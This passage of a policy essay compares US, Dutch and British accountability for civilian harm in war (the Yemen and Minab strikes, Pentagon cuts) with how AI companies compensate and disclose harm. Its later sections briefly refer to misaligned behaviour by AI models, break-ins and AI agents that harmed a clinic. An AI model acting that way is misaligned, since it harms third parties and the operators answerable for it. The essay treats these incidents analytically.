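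Congress has provided $3 million a year for ex gratia payments to civilians, which the law allows but does not require commanders to make. In a letter to Lloyd Austin, Hegseth's predecessor, CIVIC wrote that the Pentagon had reported only one such payment since 2020, although many civilians whose harm it had acknowledged had requested payment. This was before Hegseth's cuts, when Austin, who had ordered the plan, was still secretary.

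The US Department of Defense accepts that it has both the authority and the funds to pay for civilian harm. In its *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2025), it acknowledged that American forces had killed two civilians in 2024, a man in an airstrike in Iraq and a child on a weapons range in Syria. It was considering payment in both cases, but its next annual report gave no decision on either.

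Money can go unspent even when the military tries to pay. After an airstrike in Iraq in December 2023 killed two men, the American-led coalition tried to offer payments through a non-governmental organisation, but the families asked for no further contact.

### The strikes in Yemen and Minab

In April 2025, American aircraft bombed three sites in Yemen during a campaign against the Houthi movement. In its *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations*, which reached Congress in August 2026, the Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War) accepts that these strikes killed 153 civilians and injured 243. One strike hit a migrant detention centre in Saada, killing 68 people and injuring 47. Human Rights Watch (2026) wants that attack, and one that killed 80 people at the port of Ras Isa, investigated as possible war crimes.

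The department decided that an ex gratia payment was not appropriate for any of the three strikes, and it gave no reason. Getting money to families in Houthi territory would be difficult, but that is a better reason to delay payment than to refuse it. If the usual $3 million was available, the department could also have afforded about $7,500 for each of the 396 people killed or injured, three times the usual condolence payment for a death in Iraq.

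The Pentagon has said much less about the missile that hit a primary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026. The strike killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The *Reed Statement on DOD Civilian Casualty Report*, from Senator Reed's office, puts the number at 175 or more. 95.5 WSB's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026) attributes the attack to the United States and says the administration has been silent about it.

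The military opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the Iran school strike, but it delayed a related intelligence review, according to CNN reporting relayed in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. The Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November, according to Newsweek's "How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI" (November 2026).

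Nobody has confirmed what part AI played in the strike. Press reports citing American officials blame old intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, thinks bad data probably led to the strike. She argues that even if AI was involved, the fault would lie with a flawed targeting process and the leaders who scrapped the safeguards against such mistakes. This seems right, and California argues much the same about OpenAI's agents.

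The cuts may have contributed to the strike, since unnamed sources told CNN that the civilian harm teams were short of staff. They have also made it harder to find out what happened afterwards. The American commander of the war said his forces had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals, according to The Intercept (2026). Being unable to confirm such reports is a weak defence for an organisation that stops paying for the means to check them.

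### The Dutch reforms and the British review

The Netherlands has moved in the opposite direction. Its defence ministry has worked on civilian harm with academics and civil society groups since 2021, and has now announced reforms alongside its offer to the Mosul victims. Thompson and colleagues write that the ministry will publish its assessments of civilian harm as it completes them, as well as once a year. Before joining a coalition, it also intends to agree with allies on what to discuss about civilian harm, which could help victims who do not know whose aircraft bombed them.

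A later minister might withdraw the ministry's promises, as Hegseth's department did. But the outside partners know what the ministry promised and would probably notice if it stopped keeping those promises.

Britain so far has only recommendations. Its Ministry of Defence commissioned a review in 2024 and shared a summary with campaign groups in April 2026. According to Ceasefire, the recommendations include systems to track civilian harm and allegations, formal investigation procedures, and an update of the old arrangements for amends. The summary also recommends a costed assessment of a professional civilian harm capability, so the ministry has apparently not yet decided to pay for one.

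Yet Britain, without such a system, paid about £32 million for harm in Iraq and Afghanistan, much of it to people who sued. The United States wrote a far more detailed policy and then paid almost nobody under it. The periods and wars differ, but access to a court seems to have helped the people harmed more than a good policy did.

The United States has also withdrawn from work with its allies. Allam and Rose (2026) reported in *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* that no American delegation attended when a multinational group met at NATO headquarters in September 2026 to discuss protecting civilians in combat. The United States had co-founded the effort.

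### Which safeguards held

| Part of the American system | What it rested on | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian Protection Center | Statute | Survives with nine staff |
| Department-wide policy | Statute | Remains in force, but the department may not be complying with it |
| Annual report on casualties | Statute | Acknowledged 153 deaths in Yemen |
| Ex gratia payments | Statute that allows payment without requiring it | One reported between 2020 and CIVIC's letter; none for the Yemen strikes |
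| Steering committee | Department policy | Had not met for nine months by September 2025 |
| Database | Department policy and budget | Cancelled before delivery |
| Dedicated posts in the commands | Department policy and budget | Many staff reassigned, and funding largely removed from the 2026 budget proposal |

Legislation clearly made a difference because, as Just Security points out, the department could not abolish the Center or the policy without Congress. In May 2025 the department asked Congress to repeal the law on the Center, but that law was still in force a year later.

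But the department has read its duties narrowly. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, told the inspectors in December 2025 that it complied with the law because it had appointed the required senior official and the Center still had full-time staff. He saw no need for a plan to ensure compliance. The DoD Inspector General disagrees, because the official must also oversee a working policy and the Center has nine purposes set by law, three of which depended on the database. But the inspectors concluded only that the department "may not comply", which is weaker than finding that it has broken the law.

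The annual report held up better than the Center, probably because Congress asked for something specific that outsiders could read. The department can keep the Center in name with a staff of nine, but a missing report is harder to hide. The department still applies its own definitions in the report. It counted no civilian casualties from its 2025 strikes on people it calls narco-terrorists in the Western Hemisphere, and it leaves out anyone it considers to have forfeited civilian protection by taking part in hostilities.

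Outside scrutiny exposed the decline but has not yet reversed it. The DoD Inspector General's report made two recommendations, but the inspector cannot make the department follow them, and both remain unresolved. Officials also refused to let the inspectors observe a steering committee meeting. In July 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren and nine other lawmakers told Hegseth that the cuts might break federal law, according to The Intercept (2026). The following month, Rose and Allam reported that the department was considering restoring part of the programme after significant criticism. If it does, it will be because of publicity, since the statutes alone were not enough.

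### The case for voluntary policy

The same history shows why some people prefer voluntary policy. A leader who wants change can act much faster than a legislature can make an unwilling department act. Congress required a policy on civilian casualties in its defence act for 2019, and the Pentagon named the responsible official in October 2018, but the Instruction that met this requirement appeared more than five years later. Austin ordered the action plan in January 2022 and had it seven months later.

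Companies can be faster still. Anthropic took two days to find its break-ins, and OpenAI notified affected organisations although the AI reporting laws did not require it to. A company can also cover harms that legislators did not think of, such as the clinic's loss. Legal duties can even reduce disclosure, if a company that used to tell everyone affected starts to tell only those the law names.

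These are good reasons to let organisations do more than the law requires and experiment with things like flat payments, but weaker reasons to have no legal minimum. OpenAI's wider search came after Hugging Face had made the attack public, so it is hard to know how much goodwill motivated it.

### What AI companies have promised

After the July attack, OpenAI announced a framework for disclosing misaligned behaviour by its models. It also promised in July to keep notifying the owners of affected services, and seems to have largely done so. But a company can keep promises like these without paying anyone, and OpenAI's July statement and updates did not mention compensation. Meta promised a full account once it had the facts, but it can decide for itself when it has them.

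The companies have also set many of the terms of outside reviews. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review but did not use it, just as the Pentagon did not cut its civilian harm staff while Austin was in charge. That goodwill is tested when a review is expensive or embarrassing, or when new leaders see no point in it.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice is somewhat stronger, because reports go to a public body, but signing it did not lead OpenAI to report the RubyGems incident.

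Pressure can also come from customers. Crootof describes how Anthropic told the Pentagon that its model was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded by labelling Anthropic's product a supply chain risk. She concludes that private companies should not be expected to guard against misuse of military AI. If a company can lose a large customer by being careful, it could also lose one by admitting harm that the customer would prefer to keep quiet, though this dispute was not about compensation.

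A published promise has some legal force. If a company advertised a compensation policy and ignored it, an attorney general could accuse it of misleading the public, as California has accused OpenAI. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to make vague ones or none.

This is an extrapolation, but the billing firm could make its own policy harder to abandon by putting $100,000 in a trust controlled by an outside trustee and giving anyone harmed by its agents an enforceable right to claim from the trust. The $91,500 it might pay at once to the clinic and its patients would then be available even if a new chief executive wanted to spend it on something else. The firm could still close the scheme, but only after six months' notice and only for harm that happened after the closing date. If it instead announced that it might pay up to $100,000 where appropriate, the clinic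 would rely on the kind of discretion that left most of Congress's $3 million a year unspent.
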